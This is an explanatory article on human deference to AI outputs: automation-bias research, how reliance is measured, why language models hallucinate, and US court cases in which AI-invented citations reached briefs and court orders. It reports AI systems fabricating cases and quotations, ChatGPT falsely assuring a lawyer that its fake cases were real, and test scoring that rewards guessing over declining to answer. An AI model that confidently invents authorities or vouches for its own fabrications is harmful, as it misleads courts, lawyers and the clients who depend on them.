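# Deference to AI Outputs in Legal, Hiring and Medical Decisions

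## What does it mean to defer to an AI output?

Deference to an AI output means adopting it as one's own judgment or statement without enough independent checking to catch an error. The output may come from a language model, which writes text, or from a system that scores job applicants or reads medical scans. Deference matters in law, hiring and medicine because people in those fields make official findings, which are statements of fact, law or suitability that someone with authority records and others may act on. Court orders contain such findings, and job rejections and diagnoses rest on them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people follow automated advice, at first among pilots, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

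### From output to official finding

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters from patients' files. One letter states that the patient is allergic to penicillin, but the file records only that the patient's sister is. People who read the letter can then copy the error into other records.

1. The model produces the sentence. At this point software could link each statement to the passage in the file that supports it, and a statement with no passage behind it would stand out. The vendor (the company that supplies the tool) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it to make decisions) could also measure how often such statements are wrong.
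2. A junior doctor copies the sentence into the letter. This is the cheapest place to catch the error, because the file is open and the patient may still be on the ward to ask.
3. A senior doctor signs. This is a human review, a step in which a person can accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect. The senior doctor could open the file too, but may assume that the junior doctor already did.
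4. The hospital stores the letter in the patient's record. A records system could compare the new entry with older ones and flag the conflict.
5. Other people act on it. Two years later an emergency doctor avoids penicillin and picks a second-choice drug. That doctor sees a signed letter and has little reason to look behind it, though the patient could still object.

By the last step, nothing marks the sentence as machine-written unless someone chose to keep a label on it. Ordinary hospital software has already produced chains like this. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a case in which a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system in place of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse then noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet disagreed with a handwritten entry on the medication record, but trusted the display, which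 was wrong.

### Facts, scores and recommendations

How to check an AI output depends on the kind of output. A factual statement ("the patient is allergic", "this court decided that") can be checked against its source, such as a file, a law report or a video recording. This often takes minutes and usually settles whether the statement is true. A court may sanction, or penalize, a lawyer who skips this check.

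A recruiter has no document to check a hiring tool's score or ranking against. If the tool gives an applicant 62 out of 100, the recruiter can check that it read the application correctly, but can't tell from that one application whether the score means anything. That takes data on many applicants. Someone can then compare the scores with later job performance, or look for adverse impact, which is a markedly lower selection rate for one protected group than for another, whether or not it was intended.

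A recommended action (reject, operate, detain) combines a prediction with a view about which risks are worth taking. To check it properly, a person has to decide the case from the evidence, preferably before seeing the recommendation, and that takes nearly as much work as deciding without the tool. In practice, these forms of output build on one another, so a recommendation to reject may rest on a low score, which may rest on a misread date.

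### Why a language model can write a fluent falsehood

A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. The basic cause is how models are trained to continue text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the training objective rewards plausible continuations, even if they are false. When a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a sentence that looks confident. Later training on human preferences can add to the problem, since people sometimes prefer false answers.

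Errors would arise even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, and asked it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave three wrong dates. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models rarely misspell. A birthday follows no pattern: a model that has not retained the date cannot work it out. The paper turns this into a bound on the error rate of a model after its first stage of training:

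$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the same model's error rate when used to classify statements as valid or wrong. The fraction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each right date has 364 wrong ones. The last term measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and the paper argues that it is small at this stage. So a model that cannot tell true from false on some kind of fact will also generate falsehoods of that kind. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of all birthdays wrong. Case citations and the dates in a patient's history look much like birthdays in this respect.

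Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing improves the score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models from that year on a test of factual questions. One declined to answer 1% of the time, and was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The other declined 52% of the time, and was right on 22% and wrong on 26%. Their accuracy was almost the same, but the first made about three times as many errors. OpenAI concludes that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

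Readers cannot rely on an AI answer's tone to warn them that it is wrong. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil. The three models that hallucinated least hedged in only 29% of their hallucinations, and the two oldest models hedged in 4%. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code ran without trouble and the false claim was in a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation, so running the program would not have exposed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe leading systems as "jagged", strong on some difficult problems and weak on some simpler ones, so success on a hard task does not guarantee success on an easier one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it a plausible concern that fluent prose makes people defer more, but found no study that tested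 this directly.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, in work on automated aids in the cockpit. Mosier's definition describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet* applies this definition to hiring software.

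Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alarm. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. Omission errors are a problem for any scheme of human review, because the reviewer has no flag to check. The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which a person rejects a correct AI output.

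Whether omission or commission errors are more common seems to depend on the setting. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reports an aviation study by Mosier and colleagues with an omission rate of 55%, and two studies by Skitka and colleagues in which commission errors were more common.

A second line of research, which ran alongside this one for years, studied "complacency", the poor monitoring of automation that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both and proposed a single explanation based on attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

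Automation bias became prominent in medicine with a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The review covered 74 papers and called the effect "fairly robust and generic" across research fields, as quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Goddard's thesis of the same year pools four healthcare experiments, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on spotting errors in drug orders. Participants shown wrong computer advice or computer-generated orders made the error on 231 of 427 occasions, compared with 172 of 407 in groups without the computer's help. The pooled risk of a wrong decision rose by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%), a relative increase from roughly 42 errors in 100 to 54. Many participants would have been wrong without the computer, so it can't account for all the errors in the first group.

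Besides divided attention, researchers offer workload as an explanation, since people under strain lean on whatever saves effort. The evidence is mixed. Goddard cites one experiment in which harder trials improved performance, apparently because participants looked at the data more closely. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), pathology staff under a ten-second countdown moved their estimates further towards the AI's, but they abandoned correct answers for the AI's wrong ones no more often than without the countdown.

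*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes people as weighing the effort of checking an output against what they might gain from it. They over-rely less when a mistake would hurt, for instance when an unprofessional email might go to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. They also weigh their trust in the system against their confidence in themselves, and accept its answer more readily when they doubt their own. Goddard found that complacency errors rose when a system was highly but not perfectly reliable. If a tool errs once in a thousand cases, the person who checks each one will find nothing for weeks and will probably start checking less carefully.

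### Measuring deference

Most recent experiments have participants answer a question, see the AI's output, and answer again, so that researchers can see whether the output changed the answer. Counting how often people agree with the AI is less informative, since they may have reached the same answer on their own, and asking how much they trust it does not reveal how they use it. Many of these experiments are vignette studies, in which participants decide written, simulated cases whose right answers the researchers know. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same two-stage design to advice from language models.

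Two rates capture most of the information about how people defer to an AI. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The second is how often they switch to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the standard formulas. The second rate is called "relative AI reliance". In place of the first, the literature reports the share of right answers people keep in those cases, and calls it "relative self-reliance".

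Take an invented example of 100 yes-or-no cases. The person starts out right in 70 and the AI is right in 80.

| First answer | AI output | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 right |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 right, 4 wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 right, 5 wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 wrong |

The person abandoned 4 of the 10 right answers that the AI wrongly contradicted (40%) and corrected 15 of 20 wrong answers when the AI was right (75%). They ended with 81 right answers, compared with 70 when working alone.

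Other measures of the same 100 cases give quite different impressions. The person's final answer matches the AI's in 89 cases, which looks like near-total deference. The person ends up agreeing with 14 of the AI's 20 wrong outputs, and all 14 would count as over-reliance under the older method that Raees and Papangelis describe. But in 10 of those 14 cases the person had already made the same mistake unaided, so the AI did harm only in the other 4.

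Denominators also cause confusion in published figures. Reviews often repeat that clinicians abandon right answers for wrong ones in 6% to 11% of cases. Those are shares of all cases, including the many in which no such reversal could happen, such as those where the clinician was wrong to begin with. Rosbach and colleagues use the same basis when they report a rate of about 7%, or 38 reversals in 560 AI-aided estimates. In Goddard's summary of one study behind the 6% to 11% range, clinicians were right in 29% of cases before using a support system and in 50% afterwards, and they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases. They therefore abandoned about a quarter of their initially right answers (7 out of 29).

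When the output is a number, researchers measure deference with the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, divided by how far the advice was from that estimate. Someone who first says 40, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5.

These measures have gaps. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, often crowd workers with little at stake. Most research on AI advice, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), has concerned systems that predict a single label, but a page of prose can contain both correct and incorrect statements. The two-stage design also makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, whereas a busy recruiter or doctor may never form their own.

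### When deference is justified

In the example above, a person who copied the AI every time would have scored 80, one fewer than the person who thought about its advice and ten more than the person working alone. Copying would have overturned ten of the person's right answers but still raised the score. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because the person is complying without being able to tell good advice from bad. That description is fair, but it does not make copying a bad policy, since people also accept a laboratory's blood count without being able to judge whether it is correct.

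Deference is not necessarily an error. It is mistaken when a person adopts a wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught. Reliance is justified when there is good evidence that the source is more accurate than the person on cases of this kind, and when the errors a further check would prevent are not serious enough to justify the effort. Whether these conditions hold depends on the form of the output. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and so has little excuse for not checking it, even if the model is very accurate. A person given a score often has no way to check it, so whether reliance is justified depends on whether the vendor or the deployer ever measured how accurate the scores are.

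## How do invented citations reach the courts, and what happens to the lawyers?

A lawyer who cites a case is telling the judge that another court has already decided the point. In common-law systems such as those of the US and England, earlier decisions bind or guide later ones, so a well-chosen case can settle an argument. The citation shows where the decision is published. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" means page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, where a reader should find a 2019 ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in the US South.

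ChatGPT made up that address for a case it called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Anyone who looks it up finds *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. But a brief (the written argument a lawyer files) usually contains only the address and perhaps a quoted sentence, which look the same whether or not the decision exists.

The text that ChatGPT produced for *Varghese* named three real judges. Judge P. Kevin Castel noted in *Mata v. Avianca* that one of them belonged to the Fifth Circuit. That did not show the case was fake, because the judge sometimes sits with the Eleventh Circuit as a visitor, as Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) pointed out in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. The stronger signs were in the full text, which starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish",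 but someone reading only the brief would have seen none of this.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal judge to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He practised in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and thought it was a "super search engine".

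Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it produced an argument that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases. Each request assumed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT produced text that fitted the request.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on 1 March under penalty of perjury. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up the cases it cited, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it.

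Castel searched for the cases himself, could not find several of them, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Before they replied, Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and found nothing. He later testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. He compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca signed an affidavit submitting them as the decisions.

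Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. In May, Schwartz said these answers had falsely reassured him. In June, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel treated the change of story as evidence of bad faith. Whichever account is true, asking ChatGPT was a poor check because the same model had produced the fake case.

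Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. The Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) order also required them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel dismissed Mata's claim as well, as Above the Law's *ChatGPT Lawyers Get Slap On The Wrist From Court* (2023) reported. Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the fake opinions as authorities in their own brief before catching the mistake.

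In later cases, more people handled the draft before it reached a judge. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) order describes a California immigration firm where unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments. The firm said it banned AI. Mike Sethi signed the briefs, but no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. The government's lawyers answered the opening brief without mentioning its two invented cases. Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the errors only while preparing to argue the appeal. Sethi and LoDuca both relied on a colleague's draft, so neither had to decide whether to trust AI output.

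### What the counts measure

The most widely cited list of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions that Charlotin calls judgment calls, and does not try to cover fake citations in general. Some of its entries predate *Mata*. In April 2023 Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission co-written with ChatGPT, and in May an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man representing himself had cited fictitious authorities.

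Charlotin's list had 206 cases when NPR (2025) spoke to him in July 2025. It had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, so it grew by about five cases a day between those two dates. The October figure comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, which downloaded the list and counted the US entries.

| US entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| People without a lawyer | 885 |
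| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
| Lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
| Lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| Lawyers, 2026 to 10 October | 361 |

People representing themselves account for 59% of the US entries. In an analysis for Stanford Law School quoted on Willison's weblog, Riana Pfefferkorn finds it unsurprising that they depend on free or cheap AI tools, because most people in the US cannot afford a lawyer. About 20 entries involve neither lawyers nor people representing themselves, and a few of these concern judges. Not every entry records a punishment, since some courts only issued a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries and a payment in 158, with a median of $3,000.

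Nobody can work out an error rate from these numbers, because no court counts all the filings prepared with AI. The list of false citations is also incomplete, since one gets onto it only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it and Charlotin hears of the decision. He told NPR that he suspected there were many more. Opponents catch some, as in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), where the plaintiff spotted fabricated quotations in a government lawyer's response. But nobody on the government's side flagged the two invented cases in *Lnu*, and in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes, both sides filed citations that AI had invented. The increase probably reflects a combination of more AI use, more careless use, and closer checking by judges who now know what to look for, but the proportions are unknown.

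### Why tools sold to lawyers also fail

Legal publishers sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches a database of real decisions, and a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misstate a real case or cite it for a point it does not support.

Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such tools on a representative set of legal questions in 2024 and published the results in 2025. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The products tested are now two years old, but the Ninth Circuit used the results in June 2026 as the most recent independent data it knew of, while accepting that the rates may have fallen since.

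The number of hallucinations found depends on what counts as one. Magesh and colleagues counted fabrications (cases or quotations that do not exist) and inaccuracies, such as citing a real case that does not support the answer. According to the Ninth Circuit, makers of popular legal tools have apparently counted only fabrications. By that definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, would never hallucinate. The common inaccuracies were misreading what a court held, presenting the losing side's argument as the ruling, and ignoring which courts must follow which others. The Ninth Circuit expects these inaccuracies to do more damage than fabrications in the long run, because a reader has to study the cited case to find them.

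The rates also apply to single answers, and a brief may draw on many. If a tool gets 17% of answers wrong and the errors are independent, ten answers will contain at least one error 84% of the time. With an error rate of 2%, this would still happen 18% of the time. So lawyers would still need to check the answers even if the tools had improved greatly since 2024.

In *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026), Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, appealed a drug offender's sentence. He had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, to produce a first draft of the brief, then spent six hours working on it. The authorities in question were all real, but three quotations appeared in none of them, and the brief claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in a case where it had upheld one. The judges first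 became suspicious because the file Howe submitted was still named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Oregon's appeals court has since cited *Farris* to warn lawyers about AI products from established companies, according to a notice from the Oregon courts. It isn't clear how common cases involving such products are. Only 117 of Vaquill's 587 lawyer entries name a tool. About 57 of these name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each. A separate Social Science Space analysis of incidents up to December 2025 found Grammarly, a writing assistant, among the named tools.

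### What a lawyer has to check

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers filings in US federal trial courts. By signing or filing a paper, or by "later advocating" it, a lawyer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". An argument that turns out to be wrong does not by itself break the rule. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law, so an argument resting on one has no legal basis. Because the rule covers later advocacy, a lawyer who learns that an opinion is fake and keeps relying on the filing can break the rule again.

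Appeals courts have similar rules. The Ninth Circuit considers them broken when a lawyer signs and files a brief with invented citations, whatever happened during research and drafting. It therefore did not matter whether Sethi knew about the AI, or whether real cases supported his points. The court expects whoever signs a brief to have read every authority in it, and quotes a California court that says the same.

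The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, takes a more flexible approach in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), its ethics guidance on generative AI. It writes that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill). It also tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI use. This flexibility makes sense for work such as summarising a client's emails, but the stricter standard seems right for citations in a filing, because *Farris* shows that lawyers need to look up the case even when they use a trusted brand.

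Many recent errors are false quotations from real cases, so checking that a case exists is not enough. The facts need checking too. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer's brief said the other side had made a concession that it never made. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in that appeal.

### How far candour reduces the penalty

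The duty of candour forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to a court or leaving one uncorrected. In several of the best-known cases, the penalty depended more on whether the lawyer met this duty than on the false citations themselves. Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) compares two Oregon cases from 2025, which are in the first and last rows of the table below.

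| Case | False material | Lawyer's response | Result for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* | 2 invented cases | Admitted it promptly and took remedial steps | The court was satisfied |
| *United States v. Farris* | 3 false quotations, 2 misstated rulings | Admitted it when the court asked | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
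| *Fletcher v. Experian* | 16 false quotations, 5 other misstatements | Blamed public databases, gave evasive answers | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | 2 invented cases, plus false quotations and misstated rulings | Called the invented cases typing errors, denied AI use | $2,500 each for two lawyers, six-month suspension from that court |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | 15 invented cases, 8 false quotations | Gave no explanation, showed no remorse | $15,500 fine plus $94,704 towards the opponents' legal fees |

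In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit asked Heather Hersh how she had verified her brief. She first replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. When the court pressed her, she named several databases. The judges searched the case summaries on those sites and found none of the quotations. Judge Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility.

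Sethi asked to replace the invented "Eduardo v. Garland" with the real *Udo v. Garland*, and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*, calling the originals typographical errors. Neither real case supported the point he had cited it for. At the hearing, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that someone might have. The Ninth Circuit concluded that Sethi and Rounds had picked the real cases to hide where the fakes came from. It said the penalty, including the suspension, was severe because of this lack of candour. It wrote that lawyers who discover such an error should immediately tell the court and the other side, and say how it arose.

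The table alone is weak evidence that candour leads to lighter sanctions. Howe was candid and lost his fee and his client, while Hersh was evasive and paid $2,500, but their cases also differed in the number of falsehoods and in who was harmed. Howe's client was a criminal defendant too poor to hire a lawyer. The judges' own statements about what they would have done otherwise are better evidence, and they are consistent with Castel's remark that *Mata* would have looked quite different if the lawyers had come clean in March or April. Other rulings also fit this pattern. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined an attorney and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings.

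A correction has to fix the argument as well as the citation. Brinsa describes a lawyer in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, removed the quotation marks and left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. Vaquill notes that the judge in *Couvrette* called it a coverup when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that relied on them.

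### When the client loses the case

Invented citations often do not harm the lawyer's clients. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit granted the petition of Sethi's clients, who were seeking asylum. The Fifth Circuit had already ruled for Hersh's side before it fined her.

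The judge in *Couvrette* dismissed the plaintiffs' entire lawsuit over a family winery with prejudice, which means that they cannot bring it again. But their lawyers may not have been the only ones at fault. The other side argued that one plaintiff, Couvrette, had probably used the AI to draft the briefs, and her lawyers offered no evidence against this, according to the ABA Journal. The judge relied on her apparent involvement when he dismissed the claims. She said that she would appeal, and Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) describes the case as still ongoing in October.

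A New York case seems closer to a loss caused by the lawyer alone. A federal judge there imposed "case-terminating" sanctions, which end the case against the offending side, over an attorney's false AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The State of Oregon describes a case in its Supreme Court in which the petitioners admitted that an AI service had fabricated citations in their petition, then filed another document with more fabrications less than 12 hours later. The court struck out both documents and dismissed the case.

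Delay is a less visible harm. Farris has to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs before any judge considers whether his sentence is too long. As Castel observed, a client may also lose good arguments that the lawyer never looked for because the invented ones seemed sufficient.

### Should courts require a certificate?

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone who files there, including people without lawyers, to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, many of them arguing that existing rules already require lawyers to file accurate papers. It dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse, but still considered the existing rules well equipped to deal with it.

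*Mata* supports the sceptics. LoDuca had already signed under penalty of perjury, directly below a statement that the contents were true, and he would probably have given a second form just as little attention. Someone signing a certificate about AI use also may not know whether AI was used. Sethi and Rounds said they believed nobody had used it because their firm prohibited it. The Ninth Circuit did not believe them, but another supervisor could honestly believe this and be wrong.

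Supporters can answer that a specific question is harder to skip than a general duty, and that a false answer is easier to prove than an unreasonable inquiry. A form would help people without lawyers most, since few of them have read Rule 11. The Ninth Circuit evidently sees some value in the idea, since it is requiring every lawyer at Sethi's firm, for two years, to state in each filing whether anyone used generative AI and which tool. The signer must also certify that the citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

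One state's new rule, described by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", however they found them. This avoids the main difficulty and seems the better design, because anyone can check the citations and the rule covers human errors too. It is unknown whether the rule reduces false citations. Comparing courts before and after they adopted such rules would help, though the number of fakes that judges catch would again be a poor measure. Individual judges have also issued their own instructions, which the law firm Ropes & Gray tracks. One of these judges is Reggie Walton of Washington, DC, whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion in *Mata*.

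### Do sanctions deter?

The rising counts suggest, but don't prove, that sanctions fail to deter lawyers from filing false citations. By October 2026, database entries involving US lawyers were being added at more than twice the 2025 rate. If lawyers' use of AI grew faster than that, the share of AI-assisted filings with false citations may have fallen. The counts also leave out lawyers who started checking their citations after reading about *Mata*.

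Individual histories are more discouraging, although they too come only from people who were caught. In June 2025 a magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case and warned that similar conduct would probably bring a fine. Hersh had sworn to that court that her firm was reinforcing diligence and candour. She filed her brief in *Fletcher* later that year. Sethi, already facing discipline, corrected invented citations in a different case without disclosing that they were invented. The lawyer in Brinsa's account chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

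Fines are probably too small to change much by themselves. Nobody knows how often false citations are caught, but if one in a hundred led to the median payment of $3,000, the expected cost of each would be $30, less than many lawyers charge for ten minutes. The other consequences are heavier. The Ninth Circuit made Sethi and Rounds send its order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case. In *Withers* the judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years. Some judges try to change working habits directly. One in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course and write procedures for her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

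Penalties also deter people only if they know they are taking a risk. Schwartz testified that he never imagined ChatGPT could make up a case. Few lawyers can plausibly say that now, but Howe was new to CoCounsel, and Sethi did not normally check his writers' citations. Suspension and referral to the bar are no threat to people without a lawyer, who make up most of the US entries. Courts can order them to pay costs or dismiss their cases, but many will learn of the risk only when a judge or an opponent cannot find a case they cited.

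## What happens when an AI error enters a court order?

A court order that cites a case invented by AI still takes effect, and the invented case helps justify a decision that makes someone lose a claim or stay in prison. In a brief, the same case would only be part of one side's argument. AI errors can get into an order when a judge signs a text that a party's lawyer drafted with AI, or when the judge's own staff use AI to prepare a draft.

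### Orders that lawyers draft

Many US trial judges do not write all their own orders. A judge may ask one of the lawyers, often on the winning side, to draft a "proposed order" with the findings and legal reasons. The judge can edit the draft and makes it official by signing it. This saves time, but lawyers often reuse passages from their earlier briefs. If the judge and the other side missed a false citation in a brief, it can reappear in an order that looks like the judge's own work.

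An AI error apparently entered a trial court's order in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case that the Court of Appeals of Georgia decided in 2025. Sufyan Esaam had divorced Nimat Shahid after giving notice only by publication, a method meant for people who can't be found. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas and that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had already cited both in a filing whose seven cases all appear to be fictitious. The order named Lynch as its preparer, but the appeals judges made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted the cases.

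Shahid pointed out the two fakes on appeal. Lynch's reply did not address them and cited 15 cases, of which seven were fictitious and four had nothing to do with her argument. The appeals court vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. It also ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most its rules allow.

The fake cases also let Shahid overcome a procedural problem in her appeal. She had not supplied a transcript of the first hearing, and without one an appeals court normally presumes that the trial court got the evidence right. The judges held that the invented cases rebutted this presumption. But they had no sound reasoning to review, so they could not decide whether she was right about the divorce. She won only a second hearing, 20 months after she first asked the court to reopen the case.

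In another Georgia case, the order kept a woman in prison. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the state's briefs against her and the proposed order. The trial court's order contained nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. When the state's Supreme Court asked Leslie about them, she first said that she did not believe they had been in her version, which someone had revised. After the court demanded a written explanation, she admitted that she had not verified the AI's citations and identified 12 more bad ones in her earlier briefs (Land, 2026, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*).

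The Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and vacated the order. It also barred lawyers for both sides from drafting the new one. It urged trial judges to assume, when reading proposed orders, that AI may have helped write them.

Five weeks later, in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, Georgia's Court of Appeals ruled on another order drafted by a party's lawyer. The lawyer represented Black former principals who had brought three race discrimination suits against a school district, and the district appealed the order. *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (Berman, 2026) quotes the appeals court as saying that the order misquoted cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination and relied on at least one hallucinated case. The court called it "regrettable" that the trial judge had caught none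 of this. It overturned the order and held that the district was immune from some of the claims, according to *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026).

The principals therefore lost part of their case outright, while Shahid got a new hearing. The outcomes probably differed because immunity is largely a question of law, which an appeals court can decide itself. Shahid's petition depended on what her husband had done to find her, which a trial court has to establish.

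### When nobody objects in time

A California dispute over a dog named Kyra ended differently, with the order still in force. The Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) arose when Joan Pablo Torres Campos asked for shared custody of Kyra and visitation. His former partner, Leslie Munoz, refused. Her cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free.

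One of the fake cases, *Marriage of Twigg*, came from an article on Reddit. Daily Journal's *Citation laundering* traces how it spread. A paralegal sent the article to Munoz, who took it to a family dinner where Bonar was a guest. Bonar then cited two nonexistent cases in a letter to the other side, and one of them reappeared in Munoz's declaration to the court. Torres's lawyer replied without mentioning that the case was fictional, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Torres lost, but his own lawyer drafted the order, which included the fake authorities, and a court commissioner signed it. By then, at least four people with legal training had handled *Twigg*, and any of them could have found the problem by looking it up.

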